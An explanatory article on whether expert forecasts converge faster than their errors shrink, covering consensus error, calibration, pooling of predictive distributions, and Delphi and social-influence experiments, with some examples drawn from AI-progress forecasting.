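# Whether expert forecasts converge faster than their errors shrink, and how to test forecast calibration

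## What agreement, error and calibration mean

Expert forecasts are estimates of quantities that are not yet known, such as next year's inflation or the year a technology will start to work. Any one expert may be wrong, so organisations usually ask many and publish an average. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, has run since 1968, and similar panels now forecast the progress of artificial intelligence. Readers often see how far apart the individual answers were, and many take close agreement as a sign that the average is reliable. Economists, psychologists and meteorologists have studied whether close agreement is such a sign. The question gets harder when experts come to agree more closely over time, because their errors may shrink just as fast, more slowly, or not at all.

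In an invented example, five experts forecast in January the best score that any AI system will reach on a benchmark by the end of December. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and this one has a top score of 100. The experts answer 59, 59, 60, 60 and 62. At the end of December the best score is 80.

The *consensus forecast* is the mean or the median of the experts' answers, and here both are 60. *Disagreement* is the spread of the answers around the consensus, usually their standard deviation, which here is 1.2 points. The *consensus error* is the gap between the consensus forecast and the outcome, here 20 points. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, here nearly a year. Authors differ over the sign of the error. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of US growth forecasts, subtracts the median forecast from the outcome, so a positive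 error means that the forecasters were too low. Many older papers subtract the outcome from the forecast.

In a survey about AI progress during 2025, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%.

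The five experts each gave a single number, which does not show how sure they were. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, point out that a respondent may be reporting the mean, the median or the most likely value of the range of possibilities they have in mind. Two experts with identical beliefs can therefore appear to disagree if those beliefs are lopsided.

A *predictive distribution* is more informative because it gives a probability for every possible value. We can use it to construct an interval that should contain the outcome with, say, 90% probability. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so good coverage is one part of it. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

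A forecaster can be calibrated without being very sharp. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared several hypothetical forecasters. One, like a perfect meteorologist, knows the current state of the atmosphere and issues the correct distribution every time. Another ignores the current state and always issues the long-run climate distribution. The meteorologist's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the climate forecaster's contained 90.7%, so coverage barely distinguishes them. But the meteorologist's intervals were sharper, with an average width of 3.29 units compared with 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

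### One forecast, one outcome

The spread of the five answers can't be compared with a spread of outcomes, because the year happened only once and the best score was 80. One can imagine rerunning the year with different research breakthroughs and release dates and collecting the scores into a distribution, but nobody can observe that distribution. In the framework of Gneiting and colleagues, nature draws each outcome from a true distribution that stays hypothetical in practice, so an evaluator has only pairs of forecasts and outcomes to work with.

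A single result reveals little about calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains that if someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that alone does not invalidate the judgment. But if they give 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with their judgments.

The typical size of the errors over many comparable forecasts takes the place of the missing spread. Forecasts are comparable if they predict the same sort of quantity, in the same units, at the same horizon. The usual summary is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared consensus error. Suppose the five experts also forecast three other benchmarks, and the consensus missed those by 4, 6 and 2 points. Including the 20-point miss, the root mean square error over all four is √((400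 + 16 + 36 + 4) / 4), or about 10.7 points. Without that miss it would be 4.3. Four forecasts are too few for a reliable estimate, since the one large miss more than doubles the result.

Adding experts does not solve this. If all five had given 90% intervals from 50 to 70, all five intervals would have missed, but the misses would not be independent because they all concern the same outcome. Adding questions helps only to the extent that the questions aren't subject to a common shock, an unforeseen event that moves outcomes away from all the forecasts at once.

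### Agreement, stated uncertainty and accuracy

People often confuse three questions about a group of forecasters: whether the experts agree with one another, whether each expert's stated interval is wide enough, and whether the consensus is accurate. In the invented example, if each expert's 90% interval had run from about 35 to 85, the experts would have agreed closely and their intervals would have been wide enough to contain the outcome, but the consensus would still have been off by 20 points. None of the experts would have been overconfident, and only a reader who mistook the 1.2 points of disagreement for a margin of error would have been misled.

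Such splits also occur in real surveys. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1992) uses the early years of the US survey, whose respondents gave both point forecasts and probabilities for annual growth in gross national product (GNP, in current dollars) and in the general price level. The table covers 1969 to 1981 and is in percentage points. Its last column combines the paper's figures for the average and standard deviation of the consensus errors.

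| Growth in | Quarters to end of target year | Disagreement | Average stated standard deviation | Root mean square consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 4½ | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| GNP | 1½ | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| Price level | 4½ | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
| Price level | 1½ | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Late in the year the experts agreed about equally well on both quantities, with disagreement of 0.39 and 0.34. They also claimed about the same degree of uncertainty, 0.81 and 0.76. Yet the consensus on GNP was off by 1.39 points and the consensus on prices by 0.51. So the stated uncertainty was too small for GNP and somewhat too large for prices, and neither the agreement nor the stated uncertainty gave a hint of which was which. (Each row rests on only 10 to 13 years, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

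Disagreement is a poor guide even to how unsure the experts themselves feel. In the same data, when the two were related at all, one more point of disagreement usually came with 0.1 to 0.2 points more stated uncertainty. Clements and colleagues review later work on US, British and euro-area surveys and report that most of it finds disagreement an unreliable proxy for uncertainty.

Pooling the experts' distributions into one can hide whether the spread comes from each expert's uncertainty or from disagreement between experts. When every expert gets equal weight, the variance of the pooled distribution equals the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their central forecasts. If each of the five benchmark experts has a standard deviation of 6 points, the pooled variance is 36 + 1.2 and the pooled standard deviation is about 6.1 points, mostly because each expert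 is uncertain. Five experts who were each nearly certain, but whose central forecasts had a standard deviation of about 6 points, could produce a pooled distribution with about the same spread.

Coverage measures whether intervals are wide enough, and it is often poor. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, and found that 20 to 50% of true values typically fell outside. The participants were largely students answering general-knowledge questions. Professional forecasters seem to do better, though whether they overstate or understate their uncertainty depends on the horizon. In one analysis of the US survey that Clements and colleagues describe, respondents overstated their uncertainty about inflation and output growth up to a year ahead and understated it for the following year. The price-level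 rows in the table show the same pattern.

Accuracy also depends on how easy a quantity is to forecast. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, compared 928 forecasts of asset returns by a panel of seven AI advisors with what prices later did. The average absolute error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisors disagreed least, and 21.1 points where they disagreed most. A forecast of no price change, which makes no use of the advisors, had errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points in the same two groups. The advisors agreed more about assets whose prices moved less, which are easier to forecast, so their smaller errors on those assets are not good evidence for trusting agreement. All 928 outcomes come from four overlapping periods, so they amount to far fewer than 928 independent tests.

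Experts may even do better relative to a simple benchmark when they disagree more. *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Doelp, 2023) compared the US survey with a model that predicts each value from the previous one, for nine economic series between 1985 and 2017. In 56 of 144 tests, the gap in accuracy depended on disagreement, and the survey's accuracy improved relative to the model's as disagreement rose. A plausible explanation is that the model's forecasts get worse faster than the survey's in turbulent times.

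### When agreement narrows faster than error

The *error-to-disagreement ratio* compares error with disagreement across different units and horizons. It is the root mean square consensus error divided by disagreement, both calculated over the same set of forecasts. The ratio rises when disagreement shrinks proportionally faster than error.

Suppose disagreement falls from 4 points to 1 while error falls from 8 points to 4. The ratio of error to disagreement rises from 2 to 4. Disagreement fell faster in the sense used here, which is proportional: it fell by three quarters and error by half, even though error fell by more points (4 against 3). The ratio can therefore rise while forecasts are getting better.

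Although the forecasts improve, disagreement becomes a much worse guide to their error. Suppose a reader draws a band of two standard deviations of disagreement on each side of the consensus. At the start the band extends 8 points either way and, if the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, will contain about 68% of outcomes. At the end it extends 2 points either way and will contain about 38%.

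Between 4½ and 1½ quarters before the end of the target year, the ratio in the survey figures above fell from about 2.7 to 1.5 for the price level, because errors shrank faster than disagreement. For GNP it rose from about 1.1 to 3.6, because disagreement dropped by two thirds while the error rose slightly. The rise in error may come from the small samples and the slightly different years each row covers, and later revisions to the official figures may account for some of it, but the fall in disagreement is too large to dismiss that way.

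Meteorologists use nearly the inverse of this quantity. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and divide the spread of the runs by the root mean square error of their average. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, multiplies this by √((M + 1)/M), where M is the number of runs, to correct for having few runs. The result should be close to 1 if the real weather behaves like one more run of the model. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) explains that when there is little bias, a value below 1 means the runs are too tightly bunched.

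That target should not be applied to experts. A model run is meant to be one way the weather might turn out, whereas an expert's central forecast is a best guess, which leaves out most of the variation the expert expects. If five ideal experts had the same information and the same correct understanding of how the quantity behaves, and all reported the mean, they would give the same number. Their disagreement would be zero and the ratio would be infinite, although none of them had made a mistake. So a high ratio is not in itself evidence of a fault. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that errors in company earnings forecasts were 3 to 10 times as large as the dispersion of the forecasts, but this ratio doesn't show whether the experts were overconfident, because that depends on the intervals they would have stated.

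### Three ways for forecasts to draw together

The forecasts in the GNP example narrowed because a date was approaching. In the US survey that Clements and colleagues describe, respondents give eight successive forecasts of a given year's inflation, the first with a horizon of nearly two years and the last with less than a quarter to go. By then the statistical office has published most of the year's data, so disagreement and error should both have fallen, though not necessarily at a steady rate. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) starts from the plausible assumption that uncertainty grows with the horizon and then levels off. If so, while the date is still far away, the passage of a year makes the outcome barely more predictable, and experts whose forecasts converge during that period must be converging for some other reason.

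Narrowing over rounds of discussion is different because the horizon hardly changes and little new evidence about the outcome arrives. Participants exchange information and arguments, and also put social pressure on each other. One example is the tournament in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, where 169 specialists and forecasters with strong track records answered questions about long-term risks between June and October 2022, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive argument. Discussion can reduce the error if participants knew different things at the start, but if they mostly shared the same evidence, they can come to agree without reducing the error.

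Successive surveys can also ask about the same distant date. The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* answered questions about 2030 and 2040, including the share of junior staff in technology companies' hiring, and its members still disagreed substantially on some questions. If later surveys show less disagreement, the fall can be measured, but nobody can calculate the error-to-disagreement ratio until those dates arrive. Some of the fall may also come from changes in the panel's membership. Panels lose members and recruit new ones, and if people with unusual views are more likely to leave, the spread shrinks without anyone changing their mind. Following only those who answered both surveys removes that effect but leaves a smaller and perhaps less typical group.

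## How disagreement and forecast error are related in theory

Forecasts may draw together because a date is near or because the experts have been talking. Either way, the same arithmetic links their spread to their errors. For any set of forecasts of one quantity:

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + variance of their forecasts

Let A be the outcome, F an expert's forecast and M the mean of all the forecasts. The expert's error, A − F, equals (A − M) − (F − M). Squaring this gives (A − M)² + (F − M)² − 2(A − M)(F − M). The deviations F − M add up to zero across all experts, so the last term vanishes in the average. The experts' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the mean forecast plus the average squared deviation of the forecasts from their mean.

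The five benchmark experts answered 59, 59, 60, 60 and 62, and the outcome was 80. Their average squared error is 401.2, the sum of the squared error of their mean (20² = 400) and the variance of their answers (1.2). This variance divides by the number of experts, while estimates of disagreement usually divide by one fewer, as the standard deviation of 1.2 points given earlier does. The identity requires the consensus to be the mean, because with a median the cross term is usually not zero. Knüppel and Krüger's *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* traces the equal-weight version to a 1983 paper by Engle and mentions that Page calls it the "prediction diversity theorem".

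The two terms on the right can change independently. If the best score had been 100, the consensus would have missed by 40 points, but the variance would still have been 1.2. The variance would have been zero if all five experts had answered 60, yet the consensus could still have missed by any amount.

Computer models can also share errors that don't show up in their disagreement. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of machine-learning forecasts of river flow, trains one model several times from different random starting points and splits each copy's error into a part that all copies share and a part of its own. Subtracting one copy's forecast from another's removes the shared part, so the spread between forecasts is the same however large the shared error is.

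The squared consensus error equals the average squared error minus the variance, so more disagreement implies a smaller consensus error only if the experts' average accuracy stays the same. If the five had answered 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the variance would have been 200, but the consensus would still have missed by 20 points because the average squared error would have risen by as much as the variance. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves a matching identity for a broad family of scores for whole predictive distributions, and the same condition applies.

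### Common shocks and private noise

The identity can be applied only once the outcome is known. To work out beforehand how much experts should disagree, we need assumptions about where their errors come from. The economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Simon Sheng supplied these assumptions in 2010, and *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) sets them out in detail.

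Lahiri and colleagues split each expert's error into systematic bias, a common shock and private noise. The bias can change over time. The common shock here is the accumulated effect of everything unforeseen that happens between the forecast and the end of the target period. Private noise comes from differences in information, models and judgment. Lahiri and colleagues assume the biases are small enough to ignore, and they report that bias accounts for only a tiny part of the errors in US growth and inflation forecasts. They also assume that each expert's private noise is independent of the other experts' noise and of the common shock.

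From there the argument takes three steps.

1. Averaging the forecasts leaves the common shock untouched, but most of the private noise cancels. With n experts whose private noise has equal variance, the expected squared consensus error is the common-shock variance plus the private variance divided by n.
2. Subtracting one expert's forecast from another's removes the common shock entirely. The expected variance among the experts is therefore just the private variance.
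3. A typical expert suffers both the common shock and the private noise, so that expert's expected squared error is the sum of the two variances.

Replacing the private variance in step 3 with disagreement, as step 2 allows, gives Lahiri and Sheng's result that a typical expert's uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of future common shocks, with uncertainty and disagreement both measured as variances. Nobody knows before the outcome how variable those shocks will be, so the last term is the variance that experts perceive, which may be wrong. How good a proxy disagreement is for uncertainty therefore depends on how stable the period is and how long the forecast horizon is. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the probability distributions from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

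The 2021 paper uses the same survey and a survey of US consumers to test how large a margin of error policymakers should attach to a combined forecast. Lahiri and colleagues argue that the margin should reflect the uncertainty of one forecaster picked at random. By that standard, the root mean square error of the average forecast can be too small. The benchmark in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee averages the root mean square errors of individual forecasters, so it is also too low when some forecasters are noisier than others. The paper's tests confirmed this at the 1% significance level for several horizons.

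The benchmark may still fall only slightly short in practice. For example, if the common shock has a variance of 36, and the private variance is 2 for half the forecasters and 30 for the other half, the benchmark is 7.14 and the measure that Lahiri and colleagues prefer is 7.21.

### How the ratio can double without overconfidence

Suppose 20 experts forecast the same quantity twice, 12 months ahead and 3 months ahead, without seeing one another's answers. Each month adds an independent common shock with variance 3, so the common-shock variance is 36 at 12 months and 9 at 3. The private variance falls from 16 to 1, perhaps because by then most of the relevant data are public and everyone has read them.

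| | 12 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Common-shock variance | 36 | 9 |
| Private variance | 16 | 1 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Root mean square consensus error | √(36 + 16/20) ≈ 6.1 | √(9 + 1/20) ≈ 3.0 |
| Error-to-disagreement ratio | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Root mean square error of one expert | √52 ≈ 7.2 | √10 ≈ 3.2 |

The ratio doubles even though the experts have not copied each other and need not be overconfident. Experts who know these variances will state a standard deviation of 7.2 points at 12 months and 3.2 at 3 months. If the errors are normal, their 90% intervals will contain the outcome 90% of the time at both horizons. But 90% intervals that use disagreement as the standard deviation of the consensus error will contain the outcome about 72% of the time at 12 months and about 42% at 3 months.

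In this model, the square of the ratio equals the common-shock variance divided by the private variance, plus 1/n. The ratio therefore rises whenever the private variance shrinks proportionally faster than the common-shock variance. If the private variance had fallen only to 4, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5, and if it had stayed at 16, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.8. Recruiting more experts makes almost no difference, since even with an unlimited number the ratio at 12 months would be 1.50 instead of 1.52.

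Copying can produce the same ratio. Suppose that at 12 months the experts see all the answers and each moves halfway towards the mean, a mild version of the copying that goes on among financial analysts. Disagreement halves to 2 points, the consensus doesn't change, and the ratio is again about 3.0. This reduces a typical expert's error from 7.2 to about 6.4 points, so the experts become overconfident only if they shrink their stated standard deviations below about 6.4 points. Disagreement that narrows faster than error therefore does not prove overconfidence, and a high ratio does not show whether the experts copied one another or just received the same information.

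Disagreement may not even show which individual forecasts are riskier. In the example, disagreement at a given horizon varies by chance from one forecast to the next, and if the noise is normal, this variation doesn't help predict the size of the consensus error. Knüppel and Krüger prove more generally that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of a combined forecast if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased, and the weights minimise the combined forecast's error.

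These conditions are strict, and Knüppel and Krüger explain how disagreement and error can be correlated without them. Suppose a very accurate forecaster and a poor one get equal weight. When their forecasts differ widely, the average lies far from the accurate forecast and will probably have a large error. A correlation can also arise if private noise and common shocks both grow in turbulent periods, or if both are larger for some quantities than for others.

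### Why experts need not behave like a weather ensemble

Meteorologists call their set of model runs an ensemble. Their check on its spread rests on a property that Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, explain. The outcome and the runs are *exchangeable* if swapping any of them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged, so that the real weather is statistically just one more run. For n exchangeable runs:

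expected squared error of the mean = (1 + 1/n) × expected variance of the runs

If the n runs and the real weather scatter independently around a common centre with the same variance, the squared error of the ensemble mean is, on average, that variance plus a further 1/n of it, because the mean of the runs also differs from the centre. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* corrects for this by subtracting the ensemble variance divided by n from the squared error before comparing the two. The same subtraction works for the 20 experts, where 36.8 minus 16/20 gives the common-shock variance of 36.

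For 20 exchangeable runs, the error-to-disagreement ratio should be √1.05, or about 1.02. The experts' ratios of 1.5 and 3.0 are much higher, but they need not match this value because central forecasts are best guesses rather than random draws. In the model above, the ratio equals 1.02 only if the private variance equals the common-shock variance.

Experts could meet the condition by forecasting badly. Suppose all 20 experts know that the outcome follows a normal distribution centred on 60 with a variance of 36. If each reported a random draw from that distribution, their disagreement would be about 6 points and the root mean square consensus error about 6.1, so the ratio of error to disagreement would be 1.02. But each expert's expected squared error would be 72, twice the 36 they would get by answering 60.

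Even for weather models, meeting the condition does not prove that the ensemble is sound. Dirkson and Buehner show that errors in the members' average, long-run variance and correlation with one another can cancel out. They simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, in which every member had a long-run variance of 4 and the truth had a variance of 1. The spread matched the error almost perfectly. The truth was also equally likely to fall at any rank among the members, which forecasters usually take as a sign of a good ensemble. Yet when the ensemble predicted something unusual, the truth tended to be less extreme, so the ensemble forecast extreme events far too often. An expert panel with a ratio close to 1 could have similar faults.

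### Pooling whole distributions

When experts state whole distributions, an organiser can average them with fixed weights into a *linear pool*. With equal weights, the pool's variance is the average individual variance plus the variance between the central forecasts. Drawing a value from the pool amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing from that expert's distribution, and each step adds variance. The same split applies to any panel whose members state distributions, including panels on AI. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), a study of the European Central Bank's survey, calculates each statistic from one forecaster's distribution at a time and then averages the results, which avoids mixing the two kinds of variance.

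For the 20 experts at 12 months, the average individual variance is 52. The variance between experts, now calculated by dividing by 20, averages 15.2, so the pool has a variance of 67.2. The expected squared error of the consensus is only 36.8, so the pool's variance is too large by 30.4, twice the average variance between experts.

Knüppel and Krüger prove that this happens whenever the individual variances are right on average. Pooling adds the disagreement to the average individual variance, which accounts for half of the excess. The other half arises because, by the identity for squared errors, the consensus has a lower squared error than the average expert by that same amount. Krüger extends the result to the same broad family of scores as before.

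The pool's excess spread matters less as experts converge. At 12 months, the pool's standard deviation is 8.2 points and the root mean square consensus error is 6.1, so the pool's 90% intervals contain the outcome about 97% of the time. At 3 months, these are 3.3 and 3.0, and the intervals contain the outcome about 93% of the time. The pool therefore becomes better calibrated as the horizon shortens, even though disagreement becomes a worse guide to error.

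Researchers differ over whether to keep the disagreement term. Knüppel and Krüger would remove it by shifting every expert's distribution to the common mean before averaging. This *centred* pool outperformed the ordinary pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts. Lahiri and colleagues would keep the term because they think a policymaker faces the uncertainty of a randomly chosen expert.

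The two camps differ less than they seem to, because they start from different figures. Lahiri and colleagues add 15.2 to the squared consensus error of 36.8, and Knüppel and Krüger subtract 15.2 from the pool's 67.2. Both arrive at 52, the squared error of a typical expert. That figure is right for someone who will follow one expert chosen at random, but it is still too large for someone who will act on the consensus, which will typically miss by 6.1 points rather than 7.2.

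All of this assumes that the experts' own distributions are wide enough. If they are too narrow, the extra width from pooling helps. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give this as part of the reason linear pools so often do well in practice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, likewise reports that pooling can worsen the calibration of good forecasts and improve that of overconfident ones.

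The two errors can cancel. If each of the 20 experts claimed a standard deviation of 4.6 points at 12 months, when 7.2 would match their errors, the pool's variance would be almost exactly right. So a well-calibrated pooled forecast doesn't show that the individual experts are well calibrated.

### Averaging probabilities

Pooling has a similar effect on yes-or-no questions. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two experts each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. An expert whose clue points to yes says 80%, and one whose clue points to no says 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, two independent clues point to yes, and the event will happen about 94% of the time. Their average is still 80%, so it is underconfident.

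Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, found this pattern in a forecasting project. Between September 2011 and May 2013, 2,365 people gave probabilities for 166 questions about international affairs, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund by a certain date. They could update their answers until a question closed. On the two questions Satopää and colleagues plot, the forecasts generally moved towards the right answer, though some experts still disagreed strongly near the end.

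Satopää and colleagues sorted the forecasters into five groups by self-rated expertise and estimated each group's bias. All five groups gave probabilities too close to 50%, and the bias was smallest among those who rated themselves most expert. Individual forecasters were nonetheless very well calibrated overall. Satopää and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear average of calibrated forecasts is necessarily underconfident. They explain that an expert who has only part of the relevant information is right to stay fairly close to 50%, and that the average of many such experts stays there too, even if together they have most of the information.

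The remedy is to push the combined probability away from 50% by an amount learned from past questions. Satopää and colleagues tested this on questions they had not used to fit their model. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Their method did modestly better than the alternatives, averaging 0.096, compared with 0.100 for a simpler model without the correction and 0.111 for a weighted moving average of the raw probabilities.

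How far to push the average depends on how much of the experts' information is independent. If both experts in the example had seen the same clue, they would always have agreed, and the event would have happened 80% of the time when they said 80%. Pushing the average up to 94% would then have made it badly overconfident. Two experts who both say 80% agree completely whether they saw the same clue or independent ones, so it is impossible to tell from their answers alone whether 80% or 94% is right.

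## Experiments in which forecasters see one another's answers

Experiments can show why participants come to agree, because researchers control what participants see between their first and last answers. The researchers also know the true values, or soon learn them, so they can check whether a group's answers become more accurate as they converge.

### Anonymous feedback at RAND

The classic method is the Delphi procedure, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire privately. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half), and participants may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the median of the final answers serves as the group's forecast, so participants don't have to agree. Anonymity limits the influence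 of dominant personalities. By the late 1960s, companies were widely using Delphi to forecast technological developments.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured both spread and error on a logarithmic scale. The error is the absolute value of ln(median answer / true value), so 0 is perfect and 1 means the median was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7.

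The second-round median was closer to the truth than the first-round median on 89 of 220 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. The answers moved much closer together between rounds. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, because accuracy had not improved in proportion.

*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) describes a follow-up experiment with 151 students in eight groups of about 20. In May 1969 the students made forecasts for up to about six months ahead, including how long the first US astronaut to leave the lunar lander would spend on the moon's surface. Of the 40 questions, 32 later had usable answers. The average error fell only slightly between rounds, from 1.00 to 0.96 in the groups that gave single numbers and from 0.92 to 0.89 in the groups that gave quartiles.

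Dalkey and Brown also divided error by spread for each question, a measure close to the error-to-disagreement ratio used here. This measure rose on 29 of the 32 questions, by a median factor of 1.8. Since the errors barely changed, the spread on a typical question must have shrunk by a little under half.

### What the first-round spread revealed

In the almanac experiments, the correlation between a question's first-round spread and its error was only 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. But when Dalkey averaged the errors of questions with similar spreads, the averages lay close to a straight line through the origin, so questions with twice the spread had about twice the error on average. The two results are compatible because averaging removes the scatter of individual questions.

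When people answered alone, the spread of their answers was at least a rough guide to their error. After they had seen one another's answers, the same spread went with a larger error. Someone who used the first-round relationship to estimate second-round errors would therefore have greatly underestimated them.

The first-round correlation was higher, at 0.63, for the short-range forecasts, whose questions varied widely in difficulty. The groups' medians were typically within 2% of the true value for the highest US temperature in September, but off by a factor of eight for the number of out-of-state cars entering California at Needles in July. Spread can distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones and still be a poor guide to error among questions of similar difficulty.

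The students were also less sure than the spread of their answers suggests. In two of the almanac experiments they gave quartiles, which Dalkey used to build a rough pooled distribution for each question. On average, its standard deviation was three times that of the single-number answers. By the variance split for pooled distributions, roughly eight ninths of the pooled variance therefore came from individual students' uncertainty and one ninth from differences between students.

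### Why the median improved at all

If everyone moved towards the median, the median would stay where it was. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the group, the average shifted towards the answers of those who hadn't changed, and so usually towards the truth. This explains only part of the improvement. Students further from the truth also moved somewhat more than others at the same distance from the median, as if the feedback had prompted them to use knowledge they had neglected. But distance from the median had a much stronger effect on how far students moved.

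Answering a second time doesn't seem to explain the gain by itself. In two experiments, students answered 40 questions again without any feedback, and the median answer became more accurate on 13 and less accurate on 16.

### Agreement without a better consensus

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test at ETH Zurich (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). They recruited 144 students in 12 sessions of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers.

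Participants in every session answered two questions without feedback, two after seeing the average of the 12 previous answers, and two after seeing all the previous answers. There was no separate control group. The order of questions and conditions was random.

Lorenz and colleagues report that feedback sharply reduced the diversity of answers, measured as the variance of their logarithms, but did not significantly reduce the squared error of the consensus. Without feedback, neither changed much.

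After feedback, the truth also lay nearer the edge of the range of answers. One measure of this is the number of answers below the truth or the number above it, whichever is smaller. With 12 answers the best possible value is 6, and 0 means that the truth lies outside the range. Feedback lowered this number by about one. The shift follows largely from the first effect, since a narrower range around an equally wrong consensus leaves the truth nearer the edge or outside. It matters to anyone who treats the lowest and highest expert answers as the limits of what is plausible.

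Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and fifth answers. Their certainty rose significantly more with feedback than without, although the consensus had not clearly improved.

### Whose error falls?

Three years later, a study from the University of Pennsylvania seemed to contradict this. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked undergraduates 16 factual questions, such as the share of Americans who own a pet. Some answered twice on their own. Others gave a first answer, spent 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of 8 to 10 people whose answers they could see, and answered again. Half of these groups earned money for individual accuracy and half for the accuracy of the group's median.

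After the chat, answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions under both payment schemes, while students who worked alone improved on none. The spread of answers after the chat was also significantly narrower on 13 or 14 questions, depending on the scheme.

Most of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different errors. The main tests by Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individual participants, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the consensus. If the variance of participants' answers falls and the consensus does not change, individuals must become more accurate on average, by the identity for squared errors.

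In the forecasts Dalkey and Brown collected, the first-round spread averaged 1.4 and the consensus error was about 1.0, so the average squared error of one student on a typical question was roughly 1.0² + 1.4², or 3.0. After feedback it was roughly 0.96² + 0.78², or 1.5. The students' squared error halved, while that of the consensus fell by only 8%. These figures are rough because they treat averages over many questions as one question and a median as a mean. Feedback therefore helps a lot if someone will consult a single member of the group, but very little if they already have the group's median.

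Gürçay and colleagues applied their own measure and tests to the Zurich data and found that feedback had helped there too. When they applied the Zurich measure to their own data, they reached virtually the same conclusions as the Zurich team. The logarithms do not explain the difference, since individual errors gave the same results on a logarithmic scale. Gürçay and colleagues also mention a 2011 letter by Farrell, which compared what the Zurich students would have earned before and after seeing the other answers and found that the narrowing benefited them.

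Statistical power may also have played a part. Gürçay and colleagues argue that the main test used in Zurich ignores that the same people answered before and after, which makes real improvements harder to detect. The consensus error may therefore have fallen a little without the change being statistically significant, and Lorenz and colleagues do report a slight decline.

The two teams also measured confidence differently. Students in the chat groups estimated how many other members would do worse than they would. This measure could easily miss the effect seen in Zurich, because everyone in a group can become surer of an answer without expecting to beat more of the others. Even so, confidence rose significantly on 8 of the 16 questions when students were paid for individual accuracy, but on only 2 when pay depended on the group's median.

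### The kind of feedback

The Pennsylvania and Zurich students did similar tasks, but the Pennsylvania students could exchange reasons, while the Zurich students saw only numbers. There is little evidence that exchanging reasons explains the difference in their results. Dalkey had some groups write down reasons for outlying answers, passed these on, and found no gain in accuracy. In the Pennsylvania chats, what people wrote explained only about 3% of the variation in the accuracy of the group's median.

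Even the choice of average matters. Suppose two people answer 10 and 1,000. Their ordinary mean is 505, but their geometric mean, the average on a logarithmic scale, is 100. If both see the ordinary mean and move halfway towards it, their answers become 257.5 and 752.5, and the geometric mean rises to about 440. If the truth is 400, the geometric mean has gone from a quarter of the true value to about 10% too high. If the truth is 50, it has gone from twice the true value to almost nine times the true value.

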